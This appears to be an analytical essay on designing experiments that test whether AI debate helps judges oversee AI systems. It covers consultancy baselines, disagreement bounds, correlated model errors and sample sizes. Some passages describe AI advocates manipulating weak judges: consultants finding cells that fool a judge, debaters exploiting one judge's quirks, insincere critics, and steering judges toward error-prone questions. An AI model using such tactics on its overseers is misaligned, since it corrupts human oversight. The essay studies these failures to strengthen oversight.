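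Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. When the full body of evidence is balanced, lawyers may still find lopsided evidence by accident, and opposing partisans then partly correct the imbalance. But they also point out that when the full body of evidence really is lopsided, the judge doesn't see how lopsided it is. The benefit seems limited to small samples. If lawyers drew 20 facts at random from evenly split evidence, they would get a split of 25–75 or worse only about 4% of the time. With three or four facts, such splits would be common. On a well-researched question, then, pulling the evidence towards an even split is more likely to produce false balance than to correct a chance imbalance.

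Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) reach a similarly mixed theoretical conclusion in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. They compare a judge who sees each party's most favourable evidence with one who sees a neutral average, and find that neither method is always better.

In Lind and colleagues' experiment, lawyers selected facts, but no judge gave a verdict on them. The experiment therefore measures what opposing advocates supply but doesn't show whether a judge would have been better informed by it. A judge who knew how partisans behave could allow for the missing facts, but Brenner and colleagues' readers mostly failed to do so, even though they knew exactly what they were missing.

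### When the decisive fact never comes out

Sometimes neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial procedure reveals the fact that would settle a case, and the judge has to decide what to infer from its absence. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues from a mathematical model that the adversarial procedure is better even if an investigating arbitrator would be, on average, as well informed as the two parties together. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used experiments to test one of Shin's predictions, that the two systems will differ systematically in how they treat cases where the decisive facts stay hidden.

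Silence can mean more in a debate than in a briefing. Suppose a resident thinks it 50% likely that some study shows a congestion charge driving small shops out of business. She believes that if the study exists, the debater against the charge would find and cite it 90% of the time, while a neutral author would include it 60% of the time. If nobody mentions such a study in the debate, her credence that it exists should fall to

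0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If a briefing doesn't mention a study, her credence should fall only to 29%. She has read nothing about shops in either case, but she learns more from the debate because one debater had a strong reason to bring the study up.

Her inference depends on knowing how well the debater searched. If both debaters are copies of a model that never encountered the study in training, the 90% is far too high and she will draw the wrong conclusion from the silence. Damaska mentions another possibility, that both parties may prefer to keep the same item from the judge. In the city, if both debaters plan to cite the results of an earlier charge, neither may want to mention that the charge was run so badly that its results are useless.

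Researchers have also used mock trials to measure how the parties feel about the procedure, which doesn't require knowing the correct verdict. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, 111 male undergraduates believed they had been charged with something they knew they hadn't done, and went through an adversarial or a non-adversarial hearing. They saw the adversarial hearing as fairer. Residents might feel the same about a debate on the charge, and a council might reasonably care about that. But their approval wouldn't be a good measure of accuracy, since people can find a procedure fair even when it leads to the wrong answer.

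### From law students to AI advocates

Two copies of one AI model are more evenly matched than most pairs of lawyers. If both debaters are equally eloquent, their eloquence should cancel out, and the verdict should reflect the merits of the two cases or the judge's own leanings. But debaters with equal general skill can still be unevenly matched on a given question. A model may have been trained on a thousand good essays for the charge and fifty against it, in which case both copies will argue better for the charge.

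Such imbalances matter more as advocates get stronger. If each side's case can move opinion by 10 points, a debater who is a tenth more persuasive gains 1 point. If each can move it by 40, the same advantage gains 4 points, which is more than the gap between debate and briefing in the city example. The outcome of a debate between very persuasive systems is a small difference between two large effects, so a slight mismatch between the debaters can outweigh it. This assumes that the effects add up, as they roughly did for Brenner and colleagues. Rebuttal could change that, but none of the advocates in their study replied to each other.

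It is less clear how much the pushes would grow with better advocacy. On the two cases that Brenner and colleagues used both in writing and on video, the gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's audiences was 3.6 votes in writing and 4.9 on video, which suggests that fuller arguments have more effect. But the gap was 7.1 votes in their last experiment, which used short written arguments for the same two cases with students at a different university, so the audience may matter as much as the advocate.

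Human advocates also disclose facts that hurt their own side. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, partisans disclosed more of these facts when facing another partisan than when facing a neutral lawyer. Those who disclosed the most also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence favoured them, so the researchers suspect that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on lawyers, suggests that playing an adversarial role generally distorts how people interpret the evidence in their own case. A capable AI debater might make fewer such mistakes, which would leave the judge more dependent on the opponent for damaging facts.

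AI debaters will probably differ most from the law students in how easily they can search. The law student with a strong case stopped early because each new fact cost more than the last, so the stronger side still ended up with 64% of the facts. Two AI debaters can easily keep searching, so both will usually fill whatever word limit they have, and the stronger side's share could shrink to half.

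## Which part of a debate makes the difference?

The advocates in Brenner and colleagues' study never answered each other, so anything their readers gained came from seeing both cases. In an AI debate, the judge also reads rebuttals and usually gets more text than one consultant would supply. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the reason could be the second case, the rebuttals or the extra text, and some of these require far fewer resources than a full debate. Experimenters can find out which matters by comparing conditions that differ in only one of them.

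| Part | Condition without it | Condition with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for both answers | One consultancy | Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, averaged |
| Side-by-side comparison | Two separate consultancies, averaged | Double consultancy |
| Rebuttals | Double consultancy | Debate |
| More text | Consultancy half as long as the debate | Consultancy as long as the debate |
| The advocates' rhetoric | Neutral rewrite of the debate | The debate as the advocates wrote it |
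| More computation | One unaided judgment | The majority of many unaided judgments |

The last row matters mostly for AI judges. Asking a model the same question twenty times can use as much computation as a debate but adds no arguments. If the majority answer from those attempts is as good as the verdict after a debate, the arguments weren't needed.

### From one case to a full debate

The first three rows come from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the 2024 experiment on story questions. The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which sided with the consultant 72% of the time until the researchers fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts.

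In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for one answer, a fresh copy of the judge reads the case for the other, and the experimenter averages their credences. This corrects for gullibility. Suppose a judge gives the right answer 80% credence after reading the case for it, but gives the wrong answer 70% after reading the case for that one. With a single consultant, this judge is right only half the time. The judge's credences in the right answer, 80% and 30%, average 55%, so the ensembled verdict is right.

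The table splits the results by whether the debating model, before its final training, defended the right answer when it could choose which answer to defend. It did so on 66% of the questions.

| Judge's accuracy | All questions | Model chose the right answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
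| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Two one-sided cases, with no contact between the advocates, therefore produce seven of debate's nine points over single consultancy. This fits Roger's model of noisy arguments, under which two such cases could account for most of debate's lead in the earlier experiments. Starting from 68% for one consultant, the model predicts 75% for a judge who compares two, which matches the measured figure.

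The last two points are more likely to come from training than from rebuttal. The researchers had trained the consultants to win single consultancies and the debaters to win debates, so the two groups argued differently from the start. The researchers also ran one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, and judges were just as accurate as in two-turn debates.

An earlier update from the same project tested only one-turn debates. Double consultancy was about as accurate as debate (p = 0.38), and accuracy rose similarly with the advocates' skill under both. The researchers concluded that baselines without debate's distinctive features could reproduce its effect, and hoped that longer debates would reveal a difference.

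Llama 3 8B may have been bad at rebuttal. In a sample transcript, each debater begins its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation, in almost the same words. A judge who can't read the story can hardly tell who is right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small models of 2024 than about what a good rebuttal could do.

An opponent may still matter during training, even if the judge gains little from the replies. Judges' accuracy rose by 4 points during debate training but did not clearly change during consultancy training. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first.

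An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Some of the consultants' improvement seems to have come from learning what worked on one judge.

### A second case for human judges

People may use a second case differently than a fine-tuned model does. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. This was close to open consultancy, since nobody assigned the model a side. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

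Participants were right 55% of the time before any help. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time without the two arguments and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right 75% of the time, so participants who copied them would have done at least as well as either group.

Reading both arguments helped on the questions that the model had answered wrongly (p < 0.001), although this analysis was not planned. The researchers found no matching loss on the questions it had answered correctly. But people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for those who didn't (lower is better). Those who hadn't read the arguments trusted the model more, which tends to improve scores when the model is right three times in four.

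Recchia and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the model's answer. On average, the odds they gave that answer rose about fivefold without the two arguments and about threefold with them, so the arguments made people defer less to the model. An experimenter can measure this shift on any question, including the city charge, but whether less deference is good depends on how often the model is right.

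In a second experiment, extra help from the model did not make people more accurate on average. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions worth investigating, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%, even though experts had judged that, where GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

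In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that they tested only simple methods and no multi-turn debate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average than those who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6). Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy produces a good team score without anyone evaluating an argument, and it stops working once the person has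 no knowledge that the model lacks.

### The critic's first message

The May 2026 experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* come closer to isolating what the exchange adds, because they vary how much help the judge gets in assessing the same proposed solution. The judge sees the solution alone, with the proposer's defence (open consultancy), with a critic's first message, or with a full debate that includes rebuttals. The critic is a second copy of the proposer and may agree or disagree with the solution.

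The table gives macro-F1 on competitive programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B debated in the first two rows, and gpt-oss-120B in the third.

| Judge | Solution alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.787 |

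For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the proposer's defence added 3 points, the critic's first message added 18, and the remaining speeches added nothing. The remaining speeches also added nothing with the Gemini and Opus models on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where debate beat consultancy by 14 and 16 points. In all three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict after the first message as after the full debate at least 94% of the time.

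More text and more computation don't seem to explain the difference. In a preliminary check, the researchers added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 with the Qwen3.5-35B judge, which could be chance, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 with the smaller Qwen3-4B judge. The judges needed the first consultant's solution to be examined, but the second consultant only defended its own.

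#### When the critic has something to offer

Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3 when the researchers showed the same transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, a judge as capable as the critic (second row of the table). Debate did no worse than before, but the stronger judge could find most of the errors on its own.

This fits the researchers' condition that the critic must assess solutions better than the unassisted judge does. Every model that debated was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough. In those two pairings, the critic checked answers only about as well as the judge. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower than the judge's with gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points higher with the smaller Qwen models.

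The judge also has to check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem that asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that no such tree exists because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

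In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* = 0. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks, but its entry for *n* = 0 relied on a special rule that wasn't in the code, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. When the researchers reviewed this judge's correct verdicts, they found real checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge seems to have relied on summarising what the critic said.

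Five pairings provide only thin evidence for either condition, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which matters more. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion without a judge and done about as well.

That would defeat the purpose if the critic might be untrustworthy. These critics chose their own positions, and nobody had trained them to win. The experiments therefore show that a judge can learn from a sincere critic, but not whether it would resist being misled by an insincere one.

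The researchers have also revised their view of the February experiments, in which judges did better without the speeches. They now attribute the judges' apparent willingness to accept wrong programs to faults in the benchmark. They found at least one problem in 57% of its tasks, such as an ambiguous instruction or a test that rejected valid code. A judge persuaded by a sound argument could therefore have been marked wrong.

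### Many guesses by the same judge

The original debate proposal included an experiment in which a weak judge had to classify an image from a few of its pixels. A new version of the experiment, published in August 2026, tests whether a debate does more than average out the judge's errors.

The judge is a small neural network that sees 4 of the 36 cells in a picture, such as one of a handwritten digit. In consultancy, a consultant that can see the whole picture names a class, such as "7", and chooses all four cells. In debate, one agent names a class, then it and an opponent choose two cells each. The judge sees four cells either way, so debate gets no advantage from showing more.

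The main measure is how often the named class is correct. This depends on the judge because the agents look for the class and cells that will get a high score from the judge, whether or not the class is correct.

With a judge trained only on randomly chosen cells, debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points on all six sets of images when the agents searched as hard as they could. The experimenters also weakened the agents step by step until they chose cells at random. The answer is then the class that the judge favours on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, which requires no opponent and no skilful choice of evidence. But debate never beat this baseline by more than 3 points, and on four of the six sets the margin was below 1 point.

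Consultancy did badly because a strong consultant could find the rare cells that fooled the judge. Adding an opponent prevented this, and so did random selection. Debate protected the judge from manipulation, but there was little sign that it also helped the judge see more.

Debate lost its lead when the experimenters then trained judges on the evidence each method produced and let every method search the same number of options, 1,296 per image. When the judge could see the named class, that class was correct for 94.4% of the digits with consultancy and 94.1% with the best version of debate. Hiding which agent had revealed which cell made little difference, so these judges hardly used the fact that the agents were opponents.

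I'm wary of applying the ensemble result to written debates, because four random cells of a digit usually reveal something about it.

Four random lines from a book will rarely be enough to answer a question about its plot. The agents also exchanged no arguments, so they had no way to give the judge reasoning it couldn't do itself. The result is best taken as a reason to include the ensemble in other experiments, where repeated guesses may do much worse.

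### Running the controls without an answer key

An experimenter can run every comparison in the first table on the city charge, because none requires knowing how residents ought to vote. A part of a debate can't change accuracy by more than the share of verdicts it changes, just as gross movement limits the effect of a whole debate.

In the successful pairings of May 2026, the full debate and the critic's first message led to different verdicts in at most 6% of cases. Rebuttals therefore can't have changed accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, which the researchers could have established without an answer key.

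Testing rebuttals on people takes some care, because residents can't forget a speech they have read. The simplest method is to ask residents to vote after both opening cases and again after the rebuttals. If hardly anyone changes their vote, the council might reasonably leave the rebuttals out.

Length is easier to test in consultancy. The experimenter could give some residents a consultant with the debate's full word limit and others one with half that limit. If the extra words raise the advocate effect from 44 points to 54, the minimum error rises from 22% to 27%. This would be evidence against longer consultancies, although the true error could still have fallen.

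To test the effect of rhetoric, half the residents would read the debate as the advocates wrote it, and half would read a plain version with the same facts, arguments and replies, prepared with the same checks as a neutral briefing. None of the experiments in this section included such a rewrite. If 60% vote yes after the original and 54% after the rewrite, at least 3% of the votes are wrong, by the same reasoning as for two briefings with different authors. The gap doesn't show which version misled people, because the rewrite may have removed a manipulative phrase or made a good argument harder to follow.

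Asking a judge the same question many times without a debate works better with an AI than with a person, who would mostly repeat the first answer. If the majority of an AI judge's twenty unaided answers matches its verdict after a debate on 97 out of 100 questions, the debate can have added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy to what the judge could do alone.

The condition that the critic classifies answers better than the judge is harder to check, because doing so requires questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a small sample of such questions before relying on debate. No such sample exists for the city charge as a whole, but the experimenter can still read the judges' explanations to see whether the judges checked the critic's factual claims, for example by looking up whether a traffic study covered only the summer months.

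Researchers can also test whether an argument works on more than one judge, as the 2024 researchers did with GPT-4o. They didn't need an answer key, only the share of sessions that each advocate won. If a case for the charge persuades the model the debaters trained against but doesn't persuade other models or most residents, it probably exploits a quirk of that one judge. A case that persuades everybody may be a good one, or it may appeal to a bias they all share.

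## Which patterns across the four conditions count as evidence of better oversight?

A pattern of verdicts is evidence that debate informs judges only if the pattern would be less likely when debate merely persuades them. An experimenter looking for such patterns needs to know that verdicts prove rather little by themselves.

### What a disagreement proves

Suppose each condition produces one verdict, either from a single AI judge or from the majority of a group of people, on each of 100 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers nobody can check yet. To compare debate with a neutral briefing, let *b* be the share of questions where both verdicts are wrong, *w*₁ the share where only the debate verdict is wrong, and *w*₂ the share where only the briefing verdict is wrong.

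When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so they differ on a share *d* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ of the questions. The error rate is *e*₁ = *b* + *w*₁ after debate and *e*₂ = *b* + *w*₂ after the briefing. Therefore

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b* ≥ *d*

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| = |*w*₁ − *w*₂| ≤ *d*.

If the verdicts differ on 12 of the 100 questions, accuracy differs by at most 12 points, and at least one of the methods is wrong on 6 or more questions. (The limits that gross movement sets are the special case in which one of the two conditions is unaided judgment.)

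An experimenter can't tell from either bound which method is better, because debate could be right on all 12 disputed questions, on six, or on none. The bounds also don't limit the total number of errors, since both methods could be wrong on all of the other 88 questions.

The difference in accuracy depends only on *w*₁ and *w*₂, though, so experts can learn which method did better by settling the 12 disputed questions, without looking at the other 88. They shouldn't know which verdict came from which method. If debate is right on 9 of the 12, it was 6 percentage points more accurate on this set of questions, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 15% of the time. A split of 10 to 2 would be harder to attribute to chance (about 4%).

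Some disagreement between panels comes from the choice of judges rather than the methods. If 60% of residents would vote yes after a briefing, two panels of nine briefed residents would reach different majorities 39% of the time. An experimenter should therefore randomly split each condition's judges in half and measure how often the halves disagree. If two briefing panels disagree as often as a briefing panel and a debate panel of the same size, the disagreement between briefing and debate isn't evidence that the methods differ.

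*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that two experts who disagree can't both be fully correct, but complete agreement shows only that their scores are equal. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), by the same author, uses disagreement to build an alarm that never goes off falsely. Suppose a council requires 95% accuracy from every method. Two methods that both met this standard could disagree on at most 10 questions in 100, so 12 disagreements prove that at least one falls short. The alarm doesn't show which one, and it doesn't go off if both fail in the same way.

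### Five patterns and their rival readings

With more than two conditions, the experimenter can also check which conditions' verdicts agree. Each pattern below has one interpretation that favours debate and one that doesn't.

| Pattern | Reading that favours debate | Rival reading | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate agrees with the briefing, and both differ from unaided judgment | Judges learned the same relevant facts from both | Both passed on the same mistake | A second briefing by an independent author using other sources |
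| Debate matches unaided judgment, while the two consultancies pull apart | The debaters exposed each other's weak points, and the evidence is balanced | Two equal pushes cancelled out, or judges ignored both | Strengthen the evidence for one side and see whether verdicts follow |
| Debate departs from the briefing | A rebuttal exposed a flaw that the briefing's author missed | Rhetoric, or equal space for a weak case, misled judges | A briefing on the facts the debaters cited, then a plain rewrite of the debate |
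| Debate falls outside the range of the two consultancies | The exchange brought out something that neither consultant revealed | One debater blundered, or chance produced the result | New debates on the same question, and double consultancy |
| All conditions agree | Judges already knew enough to answer correctly | Every condition shares an error | Similar questions with known answers that most people get wrong |

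Agreement between debate and the briefing is most informative on questions where the briefing changed the verdict. Suppose the briefing and unaided verdicts differ on 30 questions out of 100. On each of those 30, the debate verdict must match one or the other. If it matches the briefing on 24, debate has a similar effect to the briefing, since random verdicts would match it on about 15. The other 70 questions are less useful because a debate that changed no verdicts would agree with the briefing on all of them.

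When verdicts after a debate match unaided verdicts, the experimenter can change the evidence to test whether judges are using it. Some judges could read a debate in which the best traffic study found a 20% fall, while others read the same debate with a 2% fall. The debate should be about an invented city so that nobody is misled about a real one. If both groups vote the same way, they may be ignoring the evidence, or they may care about something other than traffic. Asking them to predict the fall in traffic would help distinguish these explanations.

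A debate result can fall outside the range of the two consultancy results even if the exchange created nothing new. If the effects of the two sides' cases simply add up, this happens whenever the unaided result is also outside that range, as in one of Brenner and colleagues' legal disputes. In the city example, the unaided result lies between the two consultancy results, so a debate result of 80% would need another explanation.

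### The city charge again

In the invented figures for the city, the briefing and the debate raised the yes vote by similar amounts, which fits the pattern in the first row of the table. Little follows from this. If the question had been purely factual, such as whether the charge would cut traffic by a tenth, the share of correct votes would depend on the answer, which is unknown.

| Condition | Correct votes if "yes" is right | Correct votes if "no" is right |
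|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 50% |
| Consultancy, average of the two groups | 52% | 48% |
| Neutral briefing | 58% | 42% |
| Debate | 60% | 40% |

Debate is either the best of the four methods or the worst. Apart from sampling error, the experimenter knows how far apart the methods are on this question, but not which end of the ranking is best.

An outside premise can help. Suppose the experimenter is 80% confident that a briefing like this one moves people towards the truth, and had no view on the answer beforehand. Then there is an 80% chance that "yes" is right, and so an 80% chance that the debate group did better than the unaided group. If the experimenter also gives debate a 70% chance of moving people towards the truth, and thinks the two methods go wrong independently, their agreement raises the figure to

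0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%.

If the debate only repeats what the briefing's sources say, the figure stays at 80%, and the case for debate then rests mostly on trust in the briefing.

The right vote on the real question, whether to adopt the charge, may differ from one resident to another. In that case, the figures show that at least 10% of residents would vote differently after the debate than they would unaided, so at least one of these two methods leaves 5% or more of all residents with the wrong vote. The minimum error rate for consultancy is higher, at 22%, but the data set no upper limit on the debate group's error rate.

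Two methods can produce similar vote totals even when different kinds of people vote each way, so an experimenter should also record who drives before assigning the conditions, and compare the methods separately among drivers and non-drivers.

### Errors that every condition shares

The term 2*b* in the first bound stands for mistakes that both methods make on the same questions, which do not show up as disagreements between them. For example, if a widely cited traffic study contains an arithmetical error, the debaters, the consultants and the briefing's author may all rely on it, and residents may have read about the study in the newspaper.

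Statisticians have methods for estimating accuracy without an answer key, but these usually need an assumption about shared errors. In the simplest version, three methods err independently of one another, are right more often than not, and are equally likely to err whether the answer is yes or no. If *a*₁₂ is the share of questions on which methods 1 and 2 agree, then

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

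Three methods give three such equations, enough to solve for the three error rates. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each method errs on 20% of questions. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) develop a more general technique in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, where classifiers are programs that sort items into categories.

The estimated error rates can be far too low if the methods share errors. Suppose all three methods are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and each is also wrong alone on another 2.5%. Every pair then agrees on 95% of questions, and the formula puts each error rate at 2.6%, when the true rate is 22.5%. An identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) implies that the rate at which debate agrees with the briefing equals debate's accuracy only if debate is also wrong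 on exactly half of the questions the briefing gets wrong.

AI systems share a lot of errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Averaging *K* forecasts whose errors have correlation *ρ* is worth as much as averaging

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

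independent ones. By this formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, since forecasters who all sensibly say 70% will all miss together when the event doesn't happen.

Using better models may not make their mistakes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Switching to a different model to write the briefing adds some independence, but probably less than an experimenter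 would expect from the different brand names.

Judges can also make the same kind of error in every condition. In 14 of 20 combinations reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted rather than right answers it rejected. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key. Without one, a judge that accepts too many answers under every method would look consistent.

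Contradictory answers can expose a few errors that all conditions share. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use the fact that when answers to related questions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A resident who says that the charge will cut traffic by at least 20%, and also that it won't cut traffic by at least 10%, has made a mistake in any condition. An experimenter could count such contradictions in each condition, but the count would miss the errors of residents who consistently believe the same false study.

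*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, proposes a way that debate might tolerate errors nobody can locate. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, and lets the debater attacking a claim change the judge's answers on up to that share. The claim's defender then wins only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

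A reader asked how anyone could verify *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that people with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which gives "some purchase" on it. The experts who settle the 12 disputed questions could estimate *b* by also answering a random sample of the other 88. But the post also warns that trained debaters may steer judges towards strange questions that judges get wrong far more often than usual, so a low error rate on ordinary questions might not hold for those.

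### Verdicts that depend on the wrong things

The bounds on disagreement assume that each judge has a right answer, even if it's only the one they would reach when well informed. This may be false for some questions of value. A resident who cares equally about cleaner air and night-shift workers could vote either way without making a mistake, so two methods could lead her to different votes without either being wrong.

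Experimenters can still test whether votes depend on things that the judges themselves would call irrelevant. Before the experiment, they ask residents whether, for example, the order of the speeches should affect their vote. They then randomise the order for residents who said no. If 64% vote yes when the charge's defender speaks last and 54% do when the opponent speaks last, then at least 10% of these residents would change their vote because of an order they said should not matter. A method that reduces this gap improves judgment by the judges' own standard.

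The gap doesn't show which vote the affected residents should have cast, and it covers only the influences that somebody thought to test. Residents may also disagree about which influences are relevant. Some will want to know whether the person arguing against the charge owns a car park, while others will think that only the argument matters. The experimenter also can't add the gaps for speaking order, wording and authorship to get a total error rate, because the same residents may be sensitive to all three.

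The main weakness of testing only whether irrelevant factors sway judges is that a judge who pays no attention to anything gets a perfect score. Experimenters can guard against this by also varying something that judges call relevant, such as the size of the fall in traffic in the invented city. Suppose this moves the vote by 30 points after a debate and 12 after a briefing, while speaking order moves it by 4 points after either. Debate then looks better, because judges responded more to the fact they called relevant without responding more to speaking order. If debate reduced both effects to 1 point, it would only have made judges harder to sway. Even in the favourable case, judges could have overreacted to the relevant fact, which can be detected only with an agreed standard for how much that fact should matter.

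### How many judges, and how many questions

Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% takes about 350 judges in each condition, if the experimenter wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. The formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

which gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353. Consultancy needs two groups, so the whole comparison takes about 1,750 people. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

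The existing human experiments are much smaller. Carro and colleagues (2026) calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups, but they assumed an effect equivalent to a gap of about 25 points between two equal groups. They compared 92 debate judges with 80 consultancy judges. If the true difference in final accuracy were the 9 points they observed, a comparison of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in five.

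Comparing two differences takes more people. To find out whether speaking order matters less after one kind of debate than after another, an experimenter needs four groups, two for each kind. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects takes roughly 750 judges per group, or 3,000 in all, against 700 for a simple comparison of two groups. (Comparing debate's movement from unaided judgment with the briefing's movement doesn't have this problem. Both start from the same unaided figure, which cancels out.)

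Asking the same judges before and after a debate can greatly reduce the number of judges needed. If 15% of residents switch to yes after a debate and 5% switch to no, about 155 residents are enough to detect the net change, compared with about 770 split between two separate groups. However, the first answer may influence the second.

Multiple verdicts from the same judge give less information than the same number from different judges. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges took part in more than one debate. If 50 judges gave nine verdicts each, and any two verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of just 0.1, those 450 verdicts would give as much information as 250 from separate judges.

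Verdicts are also not independent when judges talk to each other. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. Among people, discussion raised average confidence from 66 to 71, but accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. The researchers therefore analysed each discussion group as a unit. Experimenters who want independent verdicts should collect them before discussion starts.

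Questions are a sample too, so an experimenter with thousands of residents voting on the city charge could measure debate's effect on that question very precisely and still know little about its effect on the next one. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average effect over ten questions has a standard error of at least 4.7 points, however many people take part. Spreading judges over many questions is usually better than collecting many verdicts on a few, although the experimenter then can't say much about any single question. The experimenter should also take the questions from a list made before anyone has seen how the debates turn out.

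### Claims of no difference, and predictions made in advance

Random assignment protects a comparison only if the people assigned to each condition stay in it. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The check came after the debate or consultancy, so if debates are harder to follow, it might have removed more inattentive people from the debate group and made debate look better than it is. Putting the check before the material avoids this, as does reporting the results for everyone assigned.

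Several patterns in the table depend on two conditions being the same, which a non-significant difference doesn't establish. For instance, the small gap that Michael and colleagues found between AI debate and AI consultancy is compatible with either being somewhat better. An experimenter can support a claim of "no difference" with an equivalence test, which involves choosing the largest gap too small to matter, say 5 points, and checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

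In the city, with 350 residents per group, the interval for the 2-point gap between debate and briefing would run from about −4 to +8, so the result would fail the test. An 80% chance of passing would require around 1,650 residents per group if the true gap were zero, and about 3,300 if it were 2 points.

Careless judges make it easier to mistake different conditions for equivalent ones. If a fifth of the judges in every condition vote at random, all the differences shrink by a fifth. Khan and colleagues list inattention among the causes of their human judges' mistakes, so the worry is realistic. Experimenters can check for it by comparing the two consultancy groups. If the groups' verdicts don't differ on questions where one-sided arguments usually sway people, the experimenter has reason to doubt that the judges were reading, and shouldn't conclude much from similar results in debate and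 briefing.

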